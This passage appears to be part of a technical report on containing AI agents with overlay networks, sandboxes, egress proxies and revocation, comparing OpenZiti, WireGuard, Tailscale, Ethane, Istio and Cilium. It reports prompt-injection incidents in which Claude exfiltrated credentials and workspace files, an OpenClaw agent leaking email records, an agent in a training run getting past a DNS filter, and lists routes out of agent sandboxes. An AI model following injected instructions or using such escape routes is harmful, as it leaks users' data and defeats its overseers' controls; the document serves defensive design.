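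The inner layer also limits the damage from a compromised router. OpenZiti 2.1 fixed a flaw that let an attacker with one router's credentials pose as another, and so intercept or drop the circuits on a link. With end-to-end encryption, the attacker should get only encrypted application data, but could still interrupt the agent's work.

The protection ends at the hosting software, which removes the inner layer and passes the query to the database over an ordinary connection. If the software and database are on different machines, other machines on the local network might be able to read the query unless the database uses its own encryption. An edge router can also host a service itself. The protection then ends at the router, so whoever controls it can read any data that the agent and database have not encrypted themselves.

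Version 2.1 lets the host generate new key material for every connection, rather than once for each terminator. If an attacker steals the keys for one connection, the others should be safer than if they all shared a host key.

End-to-end encryption also prevents the organisation from inspecting queries at its routers. To block a command that deletes a table, the organisation has to act at one of the two ends, for instance with a proxy next to the database that can read the queries.

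### A library, a tunneller or a gateway

An agent can connect to the overlay through a library in its own program, a separate program on its machine, or a gateway that serves a whole network. This choice determines which other programs can use the agent's path.

With a library, the agent's program makes overlay connections directly. NetFoundry's *Sessions and connections sequence diagram* notes that this removes the ordinary TCP connection between a program and the overlay software, so other programs have no local connection to use. Another program on the machine would need its own identity or the agent's credentials.

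But agents often run programs that other people wrote, such as a package installer or a command-line database client. These programs make ordinary network connections and would need changes to use the library. So even if an agent's own code uses the library, the agent may be unable to run a standard database client over the overlay.

A tunneller is a separate program that carries ordinary connections over the overlay. When the database client looks up `sales-db`, the tunneller's DNS resolver returns an address in the 100.64.0.0 range. The client connects to that address, and the operating system sends the traffic to the tunneller, which dials the real service. The client needs no changes, but any other program on the machine can use the same address and get the same path unless the machine has further restrictions.

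A gateway, such as a tunneller or an edge router, does this for a whole network, so the machines that use it may need no overlay software of their own. The connection gives the controller the gateway's identity, but not that of the machine or program behind it.

Suppose an office has 40 machines and each runs 15 programs. If an administrator grants one path to sales-db, the number of programs that can use it depends on where the overlay software runs:

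- With a library in report-agent, one program can use it.
- With a tunneller on report-agent's machine, 15 programs can use it.
- With a gateway for the office, all 40 × 15 = 600 programs can use it.

The policy contains one identity and one service in every case. An administrator who counts allowed pairs would find one each time, although the gateway exposes the database to 600 programs.

A gateway can give more machines access to a path than the administrator intended. One setting, first released in version 1.7, makes an edge router listen on an ordinary port and forward the traffic it receives there to a service. The example in the release notes uses port 8080 on the address 0.0.0.0, which makes the router listen on all its network interfaces. Unless a firewall blocks the connection, any machine that can reach that port can use the service.

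Version 2.0 passes the name of the dialling identity to the hosting program, so a database's host could treat report-agent differently from other agents once its software supports this. However, callers that connect through a gateway would all appear under the gateway's name.

A company can keep the convenience of a tunneller but narrow access by giving each agent its own container or virtual machine with its own tunneller. Agyn does something similar with a proxy in each pod. The agent can then run ordinary tools without sharing its path with other agents, but any program inside the container can still use the path, including a malicious package the agent has just installed.

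### Expiry and revocation

A path normally closes when the agent finishes and disconnects. The more difficult case is an agent that still wants to use it.

An access token lasts 30 minutes, but the path can usually stay open longer because the agent's software keeps refreshing the token. The OpenZiti forum post *Existing Session Remains Valid After Account Is Deactivated in External IdP*, by tomc, describes a test of version 2.0.1. The user logged in through Authentik, an identity provider (a server that manages an organisation's accounts), then disabled the account there. OpenZiti still allowed access more than 72 hours later.

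According to a reply in the thread, this is expected. After login, the controller issues its own tokens and does not check with the identity provider again, so shortening those tokens' lifetime makes no difference. An agent that logged in through an employee's account could therefore keep its access for days after she leaves the company.

The reply recommends a policy that requires a current token from the identity provider on every request, in addition to OpenZiti's own token. Once the company disables the account, the agent should be unable to get a new identity provider token, and its access ends when the old one expires. In an informal test, the person who replied had Claude, an AI model, try this with a different identity provider, Keycloak. The client got a 401 error as soon as its token expired, while a client without this requirement kept its access.

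An administrator can revoke a single token, every token from one login, or every token an identity has, without waiting for them to expire. Revoking tokens does not remove the identity, so an agent with a valid certificate may be able to log in again. To keep it out, she also has to delete the identity or take away its permissions. If she wants to stop only the connection to sales-db, she can remove that permission and leave the agent's other access in place.

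NetFoundry says that when a session becomes invalid, the routers end the connections that depend on it and refuse attempts to reconnect. The release notes describe two faults in which this did not fully work. In one, routers did not apply revocations to live connections, so a revoked login could keep dialling or hosting services until its access token expired, which could take up to 30 minutes with the default settings. In the other, some circuits and terminators stayed open after the agent's machine failed a posture check. The notes for 2.1 list fixes for both, and a version of the revocation fix for the 2.0 line.

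Revocation can also fail because a router lacks the information it needs. Before a fix in version 2.0, a router that received a complete new copy of the controller's data did not receive the list of revocations with it. An administrator might have seen a revocation accepted while some routers had no record of it. A company can check for such faults by starting a long transfer from a test agent, revoking the agent's access and timing how long the data keeps moving.

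Old refresh tokens are a smaller gap. Each refresh replaces the previous refresh token, but version 2.0 holds the revocations of old tokens in memory and sends them in batches, by default every minute. It may drop some revocations if more than 25,000 are waiting. Someone who copied an old token might therefore be able to use it for longer than intended, though they would also need the private key if the token contains a certificate fingerprint.

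### Data already on its way

Closing a path cannot recall data that has reached its destination. Data still inside the overlay may or may not arrive. A log in the forum thread *Controller And Router Upgrades Causing Connectivity Issues* contains a warning that a connection closed while its buffer still held one unacknowledged payload. The warning does not show whether the payload was lost or only its acknowledgement.

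If report-agent sends a command to delete a table and loses its path a moment later, the database may still carry out the command. Many databases group changes into transactions and undo an unfinished transaction when the client disconnects, but they keep any committed ones. After a revocation, an investigator therefore has to check the database to find out what the agent changed.

### How much an agent can send before revocation takes effect

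The revocation delay is the time between the start of an agent's misbehaviour and the closing of its path. It has three parts:

revocation delay = detection time + decision time + propagation time

Detection time is how long it takes to notice the misbehaviour. Decision time is how long a person or program takes to order the revocation, and propagation time is how long the order takes to reach the routers and close the connection. If the agent sends data at a steady rate r, it can send r × D before the path closes, where D is the sum of these three times.

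Suppose a hijacked agent copies customer records at 10 megabytes a second, and a monitoring program raises an alarm after 20 seconds. The table compares an automatic response, an engineer who takes five minutes to decide, and the same engineer using routers that leave the connection open for another 30 minutes.

| Response | Detection | Decision | Propagation | Total | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
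| Automatic | 20 s | 1 s | 2 s | 23 s | 230 MB |
| Engineer | 20 s | 300 s | 2 s | 322 s | 3.2 GB |
| Engineer, routers wait for token to expire | 20 s | 300 s | up to 1,800 s | up to 2,120 s | up to 21.2 GB |

Faster detection would save little time in the last two cases. If the alarm came after half a second, the engineer's total would fall only from 322 seconds to about 303. An automatic decision saves much more time, but a false alarm would then interrupt legitimate work before anyone could check it. One compromise is to suspend the agent automatically and let the engineer decide whether to restore its access.

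A lower transfer limit also helps. If a proxy limits the agent to 100 kilobytes a second, the agent can send only about 32 megabytes in 322 seconds. That could still contain many customer records, and the agent could send a small secret, such as a private key, almost immediately, so the organisation has to prevent transfers of small secrets altogether.

Updates may take longer to reach a router that loses contact with its controller. The 2.1 release notes describe a fault in which a router kept a control channel open after the controller had stopped answering, and recovered only when TCP timed out about 15 minutes later. A revocation sent over that channel might not have reached the router before the timeout. Prompt updates matter more with Connect-V2, because the router also uses its own copy of the policies to authorise new connections.

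When access depends on an identity provider's token, the token's remaining life adds to the delay. If tokens last ten minutes and the company disables the account at a random moment, the agent keeps its access for five minutes on average and ten at most. Shorter token lifetimes reduce this, but the agent's software then has to contact the identity provider more often, and an outage there would stop legitimate agents sooner.

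### Speed

There seem to be no independent published measurements of how long OpenZiti takes to set up a path or how much data it can carry, but the messages involved allow a rough estimate of the set-up time. Suppose a round trip takes 10 milliseconds between the agent and its router, 40 milliseconds between the controller and either the agent or a router, and 2 milliseconds between the terminating router and the host. If the agent has already logged in and connected to a router, opening a path takes about 10 + 40 + 40 + 2 = 92 milliseconds, not counting processing time. A session request adds another 40 milliseconds, which Connect-V2 would save.

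At 92 milliseconds per connection, an agent that opened 200 connections one after another during a task would wait about 18 seconds. That might be acceptable if the task also requires many slow calls to a model, but it would be a nuisance for a program that opens thousands of short connections. Keeping a connection open between requests avoids most of the waiting.

Throughput is harder to estimate. Data sent through routers can take a longer route than it would over a direct connection. OpenZiti also runs over TCP, which delivers data in order. One connection between an agent and a router can carry traffic for several services, so a lost packet can briefly delay all of them.

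Users have run informal tests. In *OpenZiti bulk data throughput?*, a thread on the project's forum, one user set up two routers and a controller on virtual machines that shared one physical host. In *Performance observations*, another user compared OpenZiti with a plain connection and two other overlay products, Tailscale and NetBird, and noticed problems with speed and load but did not know whether the set-up was at fault. Tests on one physical host are also weak evidence of how a network performs when its routers are in different cities.

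Published comparisons cover other kinds of system. Kjorveziroski (2024), in *Full-mesh VPN performance evaluation for a secure edge-cloud continuum*, measured the throughput and response times of full-mesh VPNs under packet loss and delay. Tolly's *BlastWave BlastShield ZTNA Performance vs. OpenVPN, Perimeter 81, Tailscale, and Twingate* compares commercial products, and BlastWave, which makes one of them, paid for the test. In the forum thread *Ziti performance benchmark*, someone on the project's side replied that its developers still wanted to run a side-by-side comparison with other mesh networks.

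The controller may become a bottleneck before the routers do. According to OpenZiti's release notes for version 2.1, many simultaneous reads of the controller's database could leave thousands of operations waiting for one lock, so that requests timed out while the machine did little useful work. Networks where many identities refreshed their sessions at once were the most likely to be affected. A platform that starts hundreds of agents together could produce a similar load, since every agent has to log in and obtain its paths before it can begin work. Version 2.1 removes this limit, but a company with many short-lived agents would still need to test how many the controller can admit at once.

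## Other designs: peer networks, flow controllers and service meshes

OpenZiti is a brokered overlay, in which routers sit between the agent and the service and a controller sets up a circuit when the agent requests one. Other systems also make connections depend on identity, but they enforce this on the two end machines, in the network's switches, or in a proxy beside each program. Where a system enforces this determines how far an unauthorised agent's packets get, and so how much code the agent can attack.

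### WireGuard: addresses tied to keys

WireGuard creates encrypted tunnels between machines, and its Linux version runs inside the kernel. Each machine has a key pair and a table of peers, the machines it may exchange data with. The table lists each peer's public key beside the tunnel addresses that peer may use, an arrangement Donenfeld calls cryptokey routing in *WireGuard* (2017).

Suppose report-agent's machine has the tunnel address 10.50.0.15 and sales-db has 10.50.0.8. Each machine's table contains the other's key and address. When the agent sends a query, the two machines handle it like this:

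1. WireGuard on the agent's machine looks up 10.50.0.8 and finds the database's key. If no peer matched the address, it would drop the packet and return an error.
2. It encrypts the packet with a session key from an earlier handshake and sends it over the underlay in an ordinary UDP packet.
3. WireGuard on the database's machine decrypts the packet, and drops it if it fails authentication.
4. It then checks the source address inside. If the table assigns that address to a different peer, it drops the packet.

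The last check means that a packet leaving the tunnel with the address 10.50.0.15 must have come from a machine with the agent's private key. An ordinary firewall rule for that address therefore works as a rule about identity. But the identity belongs to the machine, so any other program on that machine can normally use the tunnel too.

WireGuard does not answer packets that fail authentication, so a scanner cannot detect it. The caller must authenticate in its first message, which includes an encrypted timestamp. The receiver rejects any timestamp that is not later than the last one from the same peer, so an attacker cannot disrupt a session by replaying an old message.

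This resembles single-packet authorisation (SPA), but WireGuard authenticates every packet instead of opening a port to an address, so when one agent connects, others at the same address gain no access. They can still send packets to WireGuard's code. Donenfeld reports that the Linux version has under 4,000 lines, which makes it easier to check for flaws than a large TLS library.

WireGuard leaves key distribution to other systems. In the earlier example of 20 agents and 12 services, the policy allowed 69 pairs. If every agent and service had its own machine, an administrator would need 69 × 2 = 138 table entries and have to update them whenever an agent started or stopped.

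### Tailscale: a server that distributes keys and rules

Tailscale, a commercial product, automates this work with a coordination server, which is its controller. When a machine joins, it generates a key pair and sends the server the public key. A user signs in through the organisation's identity provider, and the server ties the key to that user's identity. An administrator can also assign a machine a tag, which suits an agent better because it gives the agent an identity separate from any employee's.

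According to Tailscale (2021), the server sends a machine's public key only to the machines it may communicate with. It also turns the organisation's policy into a list of permitted addresses and ports for each machine. The machines exchange data directly when they can and through a relay when they can't.

If the policy does not allow any connection between report-agent and payroll, neither machine normally gets the other's key. The agent's machine does not learn that payroll exists, and payroll's machine ignores any handshake the agent attempts. Tailscale's *What devices can connect to or know mine?* lists some exceptions:

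- A machine can see every machine that may connect to it, even if it may not connect back. If a monitoring server checks on the agent, the agent's machine knows about that server.
- A machine can see all other machines logged in as the same user. If an analyst runs an agent under her own account, the agent's machine also knows about her laptop and phone.

Knowing about a machine does not give the agent permission to connect to it. The receiving machine enforces the rules, so an attacker who takes over the agent's machine cannot remove them. Suppose the policy lets report-agent use the database's query port but not its remote login port. A packet for the login port still travels through the tunnel, and the database machine has to process it. Tailscale's software there decrypts the packet and drops it before it reaches the login program.

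A new Tailscale network starts with a policy that lets every machine connect to every other. With 20 machines, that allows 20 × 19 = 380 connections, counting each direction separately. Tailscale denies all connections by default only once an administrator deletes this policy.

Each machine keeps a connection open to the coordination server, so a revocation normally takes effect almost at once. If the server becomes unavailable, the machines continue with the keys and rules they already have, so a hijacked agent could keep its paths even if an administrator tried to revoke them. Tailscale wrote in 2021 that a machine cut off from the server could keep old keys for a few hours, while its *What happens if the coordination server is down?* says that machines can communicate until a key expires. Tailscale (2025) recorded a partial outage of the coordination server on 19 November and declared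 it over about two hours after identifying the cause.

### Ethane: the first packet goes to a controller

A peer network leaves the underlay as it is, but Ethane, an experimental network at Stanford University, changed it so that a machine could not get an ordinary packet across without a decision from the controller. *Ethane* (Casado, Freedman and colleagues, 2007) describes switches with almost no logic of their own. Each switch has a table of flows, where a flow is roughly one connection between two programs.

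When a machine starts a connection, its switch finds no matching entry and forwards the first packet to the controller, noting which physical port it came from. The controller identifies the sender and checks the policy. If the policy allows the flow, the controller picks a route, adds an entry to every switch along it and sends the packet back for delivery. Later packets follow the entries without involving the controller. If the policy forbids the flow, the first packet never reaches its destination. The controller can also send a flow through an inspection proxy or revoke it by removing its entries.

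The controller can identify who sent a packet because it assigns every machine's IP address. It ties that address to the machine's registered hardware address and to a switch port, and users can log in through a web page. It also records these bindings, so an investigator can later find out which machine or user sent a packet.

Casado and colleagues ran Ethane in Stanford's computer science department for four months. The network had 19 switches and about 300 machines, with about 120 of them active in any five-minute period. The controller was one desktop computer with a 1.6 GHz processor. The policy file had only 132 lines, partly because the researchers left out old firewall rules that no longer applied.

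The controller received 30 to 40 requests for new flows a second, with a peak of 750. In a load test it handled up to 11,000 a second and set up each flow in less than 1.5 milliseconds. If each agent opened five new connections a second, 2,000 agents would produce 10,000 requests a second, which is within the tested range. The hardware is now very old, so processing power seems unlikely to rule out central control of every connection. But the controller and switches were on one campus, and a controller in another city would add tens of milliseconds to each new connection.

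The researchers also crashed the controller while a program downloaded 275 files. The downloads took 26 seconds without a crash and 43 seconds with four crashes. Each crash interrupted the active flows until the controller restarted and approved them again. The paper proposes backup controllers with up-to-date records to shorten these interruptions.

Ethane could enforce default deny, but the Stanford policy apparently did not. The paper's sample policy, which derives from Stanford's, ends with a rule that allows every flow no earlier rule has matched. A hostile machine could also use broadcast discovery to send packets to machines it had no permission to contact. Machines often broadcast a message to find a printer or an address, and unless the controller could answer the message itself, it had to let it through to every machine that might respond. Broadcast discovery accounted for over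 90 per cent of flows.

Ethane's treatment of identity would also need to change for AI agents. If several users were logged in to one machine, the controller applied the least restrictive of their permissions, so an agent on an analyst's computer could receive all of the analyst's permissions. Machines that shared a switch port could copy each other's hardware addresses, and containers on one server might do the same. Casado and colleagues considered giving each user a virtual machine with its own hardware address, which would also work for agents.

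Few companies rebuilt their physical networks this way, but the approach spread in software. Casado later co-founded Nicira. VMware bought the company in 2012 and used its technology in the NSX products. These control traffic between virtual machines, so an organisation can apply central rules without replacing its switches.

### Istio: a proxy beside each program

A service mesh is a set of proxies that carry the traffic between an organisation's programs. Istio is a widely used open-source service mesh, mostly for Kubernetes. Its original form puts a proxy in each pod and changes the pod's network settings so that traffic passes through the proxy. A newer form, ambient mode, shares one proxy among all the pods on a machine.

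Istio's controller gives each proxy a certificate with a SPIFFE name derived from the pod's Kubernetes service account. When report-agent contacts a billing service, its proxy opens a mutual TLS connection to the service's proxy, which forwards the request only if the authorisation rules allow it. Neither program needs changes or handles the certificates.

The proxy can read the contents of web requests because it decrypts them, so a rule can let report-agent read invoices but not delete them. Neither WireGuard nor an encrypted OpenZiti circuit can do this by itself. For an ordinary database connection, Istio's rules generally cover only the caller's identity, address and port.

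An agent without permission can still connect to the service's proxy. Kubernetes gives each pod an IP address, and any pod can reach any other unless a separate rule blocks it. Istio runs on top of that network and does not remove the routes between pods. If the agent sends a packet to the billing service's address, the network delivers it to the service's pod, where the proxy accepts the TCP connection and begins a TLS handshake. The proxy may then refuse the agent, but any agent in the cluster could exploit a flaw like Heartbleed in the proxy's TLS code.

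Istio's default settings are also permissive. If no authorisation rule applies to a service, its proxy allows every request, and it accepts both unencrypted and mutual TLS connections. To change this, an administrator has to require mutual TLS and add a rule that denies any request not explicitly allowed. Even then, the rules don't protect pods without a proxy or ports excluded from the proxy.

The proxy in the agent's pod is a weak enforcement point because a program with enough privileges in the pod may be able to bypass it. The proxy on the service's side still checks the connection, but a website outside the mesh has no such proxy, so Istio alone cannot reliably limit what a hijacked agent sends to the internet.

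### Cilium: rules in the kernel

Cilium, which provides networking for Kubernetes, can drop a packet that Istio would deliver to a proxy. It uses eBPF, a way to run small, checked programs inside the Linux kernel. These programs examine packets as they enter or leave each pod.

Cilium derives a pod's identity from the labels that administrators attach to it, such as `app=report-agent`. It gives each distinct set of security-relevant labels a number, so 50 copies of report-agent with the same labels share one identity. When a packet arrives, the kernel reads the sender's number from the packet or looks it up by source address, then checks whether a rule allows that identity to use the port.

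With an ingress rule on the database, the kernel on the database's machine drops the agent's packet before it enters the database's pod. With an egress rule on the agent, the kernel on the agent's machine drops the packet before it reaches the network. In both cases, the route to the database's address may still exist, but the agent cannot use it.

As with Istio, default deny takes some configuration. A pod allows all incoming and outgoing traffic until a rule for that direction applies to it.

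Label-based identities are also easier to forge than certificates. The kernel relies on Cilium's record of each pod's labels, and the agent does not have to prove it holds a private key. Anyone who can change a pod's labels can change its permissions. An attacker who escapes from a container and takes over the machine's kernel could disable its egress rules and might be able to send packets under another pod's identity.

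### How the designs compare

The table assumes that an administrator has replaced any default rules that allow everything. "Controller" means whichever server distributes the identities and rules.

| Design | Unit of identity | Moment of decision | Place of enforcement | Can an unauthorised agent send the service a packet? | If the controller stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brokered overlay (OpenZiti) | Enrolled program, machine or gateway | When the agent dials | Controller and routers | Not over the overlay | Open circuits continue, but most new ones fail |
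| WireGuard with Tailscale | Machine, tied to a user or tag | When the server distributes keys and rules | Receiving machine | Only to WireGuard's port, which ignores it | Existing keys and rules keep working, but updates stop |
| Ethane | Machine, user and switch port | At the first packet of a flow | Every switch on the route | No, apart from broadcasts | Flows stop until a controller recovers |
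| Istio | Kubernetes account | After the TLS handshake, and at each web request | Proxy on the service's side | Yes, as far as the proxy | Existing proxies work until their certificates expire, after 24 hours by default |
| Cilium | Set of pod labels | When a packet enters or leaves a pod | Kernel at either end | Not with an egress rule; otherwise as far as the service's machine | Existing rules stay in force, but updates stop |

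The answers for OpenZiti and Tailscale also hold only if the service does not listen on an ordinary network the agent can use. Otherwise the agent can bypass both.

Under a strict version of "no path before authorisation", nothing an agent sends can reach a service, or a proxy acting for that service, until a policy allows that connection. A brokered overlay meets this standard if the agent has no access to the underlay. Ethane would also meet it under default deny if the controller handled or blocked broadcasts. Cilium meets it with egress rules, although its evidence of the agent's identity is weaker.

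Tailscale meets the standard when policy allows neither machine to connect to the other, because neither has the other's key. If policy allows the agent to use one port on a machine, or allows that machine to connect to the agent, the tunnel exists. The agent's forbidden packets can then travel through it to the filter, so Tailscale only approximates the standard. Istio also approximates it, because the agent connects to the proxy before the proxy authorises the agent.

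The designs also differ in how long a path lasts. OpenZiti and Ethane create a route when an agent needs it, so the controller can take the time or the current task into account. Tailscale and Cilium distribute rules in advance, so a permitted path remains available while the agent is idle. With either, an organisation that wants to grant access for half an hour needs software to change the rules when that period starts and ends.

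A strict design isn't always the most useful one for limiting an agent. If a support agent needs the billing service every day, hiding the service from other agents will not stop this one from deleting invoices, but Istio's rules on individual requests might. A company can use Cilium to block every service the agent doesn't need and Istio to limit which requests it can send to the rest.

### How organisations combine products

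NIST worked with 24 technology companies to find out how commercial products fit together. Borchert, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, describe 19 laboratory systems, which they call builds. Six of them rely only on enhanced identity governance, where an identity system controls access to each resource. Of the other 13, ten have a software-defined perimeter, and some use one or both of these approaches:

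- Microsegmentation, in six builds, places resources on separate network segments behind gateways, or runs a firewall on each machine.
- Secure access service edge, in five builds, is mainly a cloud service that combines network connections with security checks such as web filtering.

Eight of the 13 combine approaches, and even a build that uses only one approach needs many products. In one build, Appgate's controller decides who may connect and its gateways enforce the decision. Okta authenticates users, Ivanti manages their devices, Zimperium looks for threats on phones, Tenable scans for vulnerabilities and IBM collects the logs. Another build uses VMware's NSX-T alongside two other VMware products that make access decisions. A build based on Amazon's services uses Verified Access and VPC Lattice, and is the closest of the 19 to a service mesh.

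The early identity-based builds did not meet the strict standard. Borchert and colleagues report that two of them had no tool to keep an unauthenticated machine off the network. Identity products made the access decisions but typically could not direct routers, switches and firewalls to enforce them. Later builds added connectors, which are proxies that let authorised users reach an internal resource and hide it from everyone else.

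The guide is about ordinary company systems such as laptops and servers. One of its eight groups of test scenarios covers connections between services, but AI agents do not have a separate group. NIST says it does not certify or endorse the products. The builds are therefore good evidence that the products can work together, but weaker evidence of how well they would contain a hijacked agent.

Combining products also splits the policy. Many of the builds have several policy engines, each with its own rules, and Borchert and colleagues found that this makes the whole policy hard to understand and manage. The engines usually don't share risk data either. One might record that a machine has failed a security check while another records that its user is behaving suspiciously. In one build, Forescout's software could receive reports from Microsoft's that a machine had broken the rules, but could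 not pass on problems it detected itself.

One engine may therefore revoke an AI agent's access while another still allows it. Suppose a company uses Tailscale to connect its offices and Istio inside its cluster. An administrator who removes report-agent's machine from Tailscale does not change the agent's Istio permissions, so a copy running inside the cluster can still use the billing service. To stop every copy, she needs a list of all the systems that recognise the agent and has to revoke its access in each one.

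## Closing the agent's other routes out of its machine

An overlay network gives an agent new paths but leaves the machine's ordinary ones in place. Suppose the policy lets report-agent use only sales-db and the model interface. If other programs on its machine can still use the ordinary network, a hijacked agent can start one of them and use it to post the sales records to any website.

### The routes an overlay leaves open

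The default route is usually the widest of these. This entry in the machine's routing table covers every address without an entry of its own, and it normally leads to the internet. An administrator can delete it, but then has to add routes to the few addresses the overlay software uses to reach its controller and routers.

DNS lookups can leak data even when web traffic is blocked. To look up a name, a machine sends it to a DNS resolver, which may forward it to the server responsible for that domain. An attacker who runs such a server sees every name that reaches it, and a single name is long enough to contain a private key. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends limiting lookups to designated trusted resolvers. The resolver also has to block unapproved names, since otherwise it would forward names in the attacker's domain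 too. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an agent in a training run had got past a filter on DNS lookups, according to the Press Trust of India.

Many machines have both an IPv4 and an IPv6 address. The two versions of the internet protocol have separate routing tables, and on Linux the `iptables` command sets firewall rules for IPv4 only. An administrator who blocks all outgoing IPv4 traffic may leave the agent free to use IPv6. She can turn IPv6 off in the agent's environment or write equivalent rules for both versions.

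Cloud providers also run a metadata service, usually at the address 169.254.169.254, where a virtual machine can look up information about itself. Its responses often include temporary credentials for the company's cloud account. These requests don't pass through the firewall at the edge of the company's network, so the administrator has to block the address at the agent's machine, and should also give the machine's cloud identity few permissions in case the block fails.

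Some routes don't use the network. A Unix socket lets two programs on one machine exchange data through what looks like a file, so firewall rules for internet traffic do not apply. Docker, a common program for running containers, receives commands through such a socket. An agent that can write to that socket can usually take over the host (the machine that runs the containers) by starting a container with the host's whole disk attached.

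An agent that shares storage with other programs can write a file that makes one of them send data for it. NVIDIA mentions `~/.zshrc`, which a command shell runs when it starts, and the settings of coding tools, which can contain commands that run outside any sandbox. If an analyst opens a shared project on her laptop, a command planted there by the agent may run with her network access. NVIDIA therefore treats two rules about files as mandatory, along with egress controls. The agent must not write outside its workspace, and it must not change agent configuration files anywhere, even if the user approves.

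Containers on one host often share a virtual network, so an agent in one container may be able to connect to the others without a packet leaving the machine. Containers in the same Kubernetes pod can also connect to each other's ports through `localhost`.

### Separate namespaces, kernels and machines

Starting the agent with no network and adding only what it needs is safer than closing these routes one at a time, because an administrator can easily miss one. On Linux she can do this with a network namespace, which has its own interfaces, routing table and firewall rules. A new namespace has no connection to anything outside it. She can then attach one virtual cable, leading to the overlay's tunneller or to a proxy.

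The protection a network namespace gives depends on what it is connected to. Docker gives each container its own network namespace, but by default connects it to a shared network with internet access. A network namespace also doesn't hide files, so the agent needs a separate mount namespace, which determines the files and folders it can see. If Docker's socket is not among them, the agent cannot open it.

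All the namespaces on a machine share one Linux kernel, so attackers who exploit a flaw in it may be able to escape their namespaces. gVisor, an open-source project from Google, reduces this risk by placing a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host's kernel. A virtual machine goes further by giving the agent its own full kernel and simulated hardware. To escape, an attacker then has to find a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart.

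Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes using a different design for each of three products:

- In the claude.ai chat service, code runs in a temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers.
- Claude Code, a tool for developers, runs on the user's machine in a sandbox built from the operating system's own restrictions, which deny network access by default. Adding this sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 per cent.
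- Claude Cowork, for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's desktop and can see only the folders the user shares with it.

Anthropic chose among these partly by how well users can judge what the agent is doing. A developer can usually read a shell command and decide whether to let it run outside the sandbox, but most office workers can't, so Cowork's boundary should not depend on their approval. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can cause a command to run unsandboxed.

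Cowork's first version had no such process, because the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine. If the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable. Anthropic moved the agent's main program out and left only its code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some of them have to work with other programs on the host. The virtual machine's limits do not apply to these servers, so an administrator has to treat each one as another possible route out.

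Cowork can share a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. A symbolic link, a file that points to another location, could lead from a shared folder to a private one, so the software must follow a link to its destination before checking whether that location is allowed.

Isolation also hides the agent from its owner's security tools. Companies that evaluated Cowork asked why their monitoring software could not see inside the virtual machine, and Anthropic answered that the barrier confining the agent also blocks the monitoring software. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

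### Egress rules and a proxy outside the agent's control

Most agents need some services that are not on the overlay, such as a package registry. A common solution is to send all non-overlay traffic through a proxy that checks each destination against an allowlist.

The agent must not be able to bypass the proxy. Many programs read the proxy's address from a setting called `HTTP_PROXY`, but a program can ignore the setting and connect directly. A firewall outside the agent's environment can block these direct connections by dropping all traffic except traffic to the proxy. NVIDIA similarly argues for putting controls in the operating system instead of the agent's own software, because the agent's software can inspect a command before it starts, but not what the resulting program does or which other programs it launches.

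In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up instructions. One step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences against injection had nothing unusual to detect because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only egress controls and limits on which files the agent can read would have stopped the attack.

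A proxy can also keep credentials away from the agent. Suppose report-agent needs a file from a private code repository:

1. The agent sends an ordinary web request with no password or token.
2. The network delivers the request to the proxy, which identifies the sandbox it came from.
3. The proxy checks whether that sandbox may make this request to this destination.
4. If so, it adds the repository's token, forwards the request and returns the answer.

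The agent cannot leak the token because it never has it. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a commercial version of this proxy, which runs on the same machine as the sandbox but outside it. Developers write the proxy's rules as short programs, so a rule can choose a different secret for each sandbox or reject every request that isn't a GET, the kind that normally only fetches data. Rules can also change during a run, so an agent might have access to a package registry while it installs libraries and lose it before it starts work.

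Such a proxy has to decrypt the agent's TLS traffic to inspect requests and add credentials. Software in the sandbox must therefore trust certificates that the proxy issues, and a program that accepts only the service's own certificate will fail to connect. Limiting the agent to GET requests doesn't stop every leak, since the URL can contain stolen data.

A hijacked agent can still misuse the proxy's credentials while it runs, and it may also use credentials supplied by an attacker. Anthropic describes a vulnerability report in which a malicious file in a Cowork workspace contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to the attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork's proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's API was on the allowlist.

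Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying that machine's own session token. It concluded that an allowlist entry gives access to every function at that destination. It also noted that its own allowlist proxy had failed, while the hypervisors and gVisor had been dependable. Many more people had attacked and repaired those over the years.

### Nine agents at a healthcare company

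*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) combines several of these mechanisms in a design for nine AI agents at a healthcare technology company. The agents use OpenClaw, an open-source framework that gives an agent a command shell, files and messaging accounts. Maiti starts from a two-week study in which Shapira and colleagues tried to misuse OpenClaw agents in a live laboratory and documented eleven cases. In one, an agent disclosed 124 email records to someone who had no right to them.

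The design has four layers:

1. **Isolation.** Each agent runs in a gVisor container on Kubernetes. Maiti puts the cost at 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new connection, which is little beside the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds the model takes to answer. Reading files in sequence takes 20 to 40 per cent longer.
2. **Credentials.** A second container in the same pod, called a sidecar, holds the API keys and adds them to the agent's requests. It also limits the rate, size and destination of requests.
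3. **Egress.** Kubernetes network rules give each type of agent an allowlist. Research and development agents may contact Anthropic, GitHub and Linear, a project tracker. Operations agents may contact Anthropic, Slack and Telegram.
4. **Prompts.** The framework attaches a trusted record of who sent each message, and labels message contents and tool output as untrusted. Maiti calls this layer the most brittle, because it works only if the model follows instructions about how to read its input.

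The second and third layers may leave a gap. Kubernetes network rules apply to a whole pod, so rules that allow the sidecar to contact Anthropic or Telegram also allow the agent's container to do so. The container has no company key, but it could use a key that an attacker supplied, as in the Cowork case.

On 11 March 2026, another OpenClaw agent, Tony, used its remote login access to audit all nine machines for exposed secrets, loose file permissions and differences in configuration. It reported four high-severity problems on three machines. One machine's shell start-up file contained 12 API keys, another's contained a key for Amazon's AI service, and two machines had credential files that any program on them could read. Automated procedures fixed all four the same day, but four medium-severity findings about scattered secrets files stayed open. The other six machines had nothing above low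 severity.

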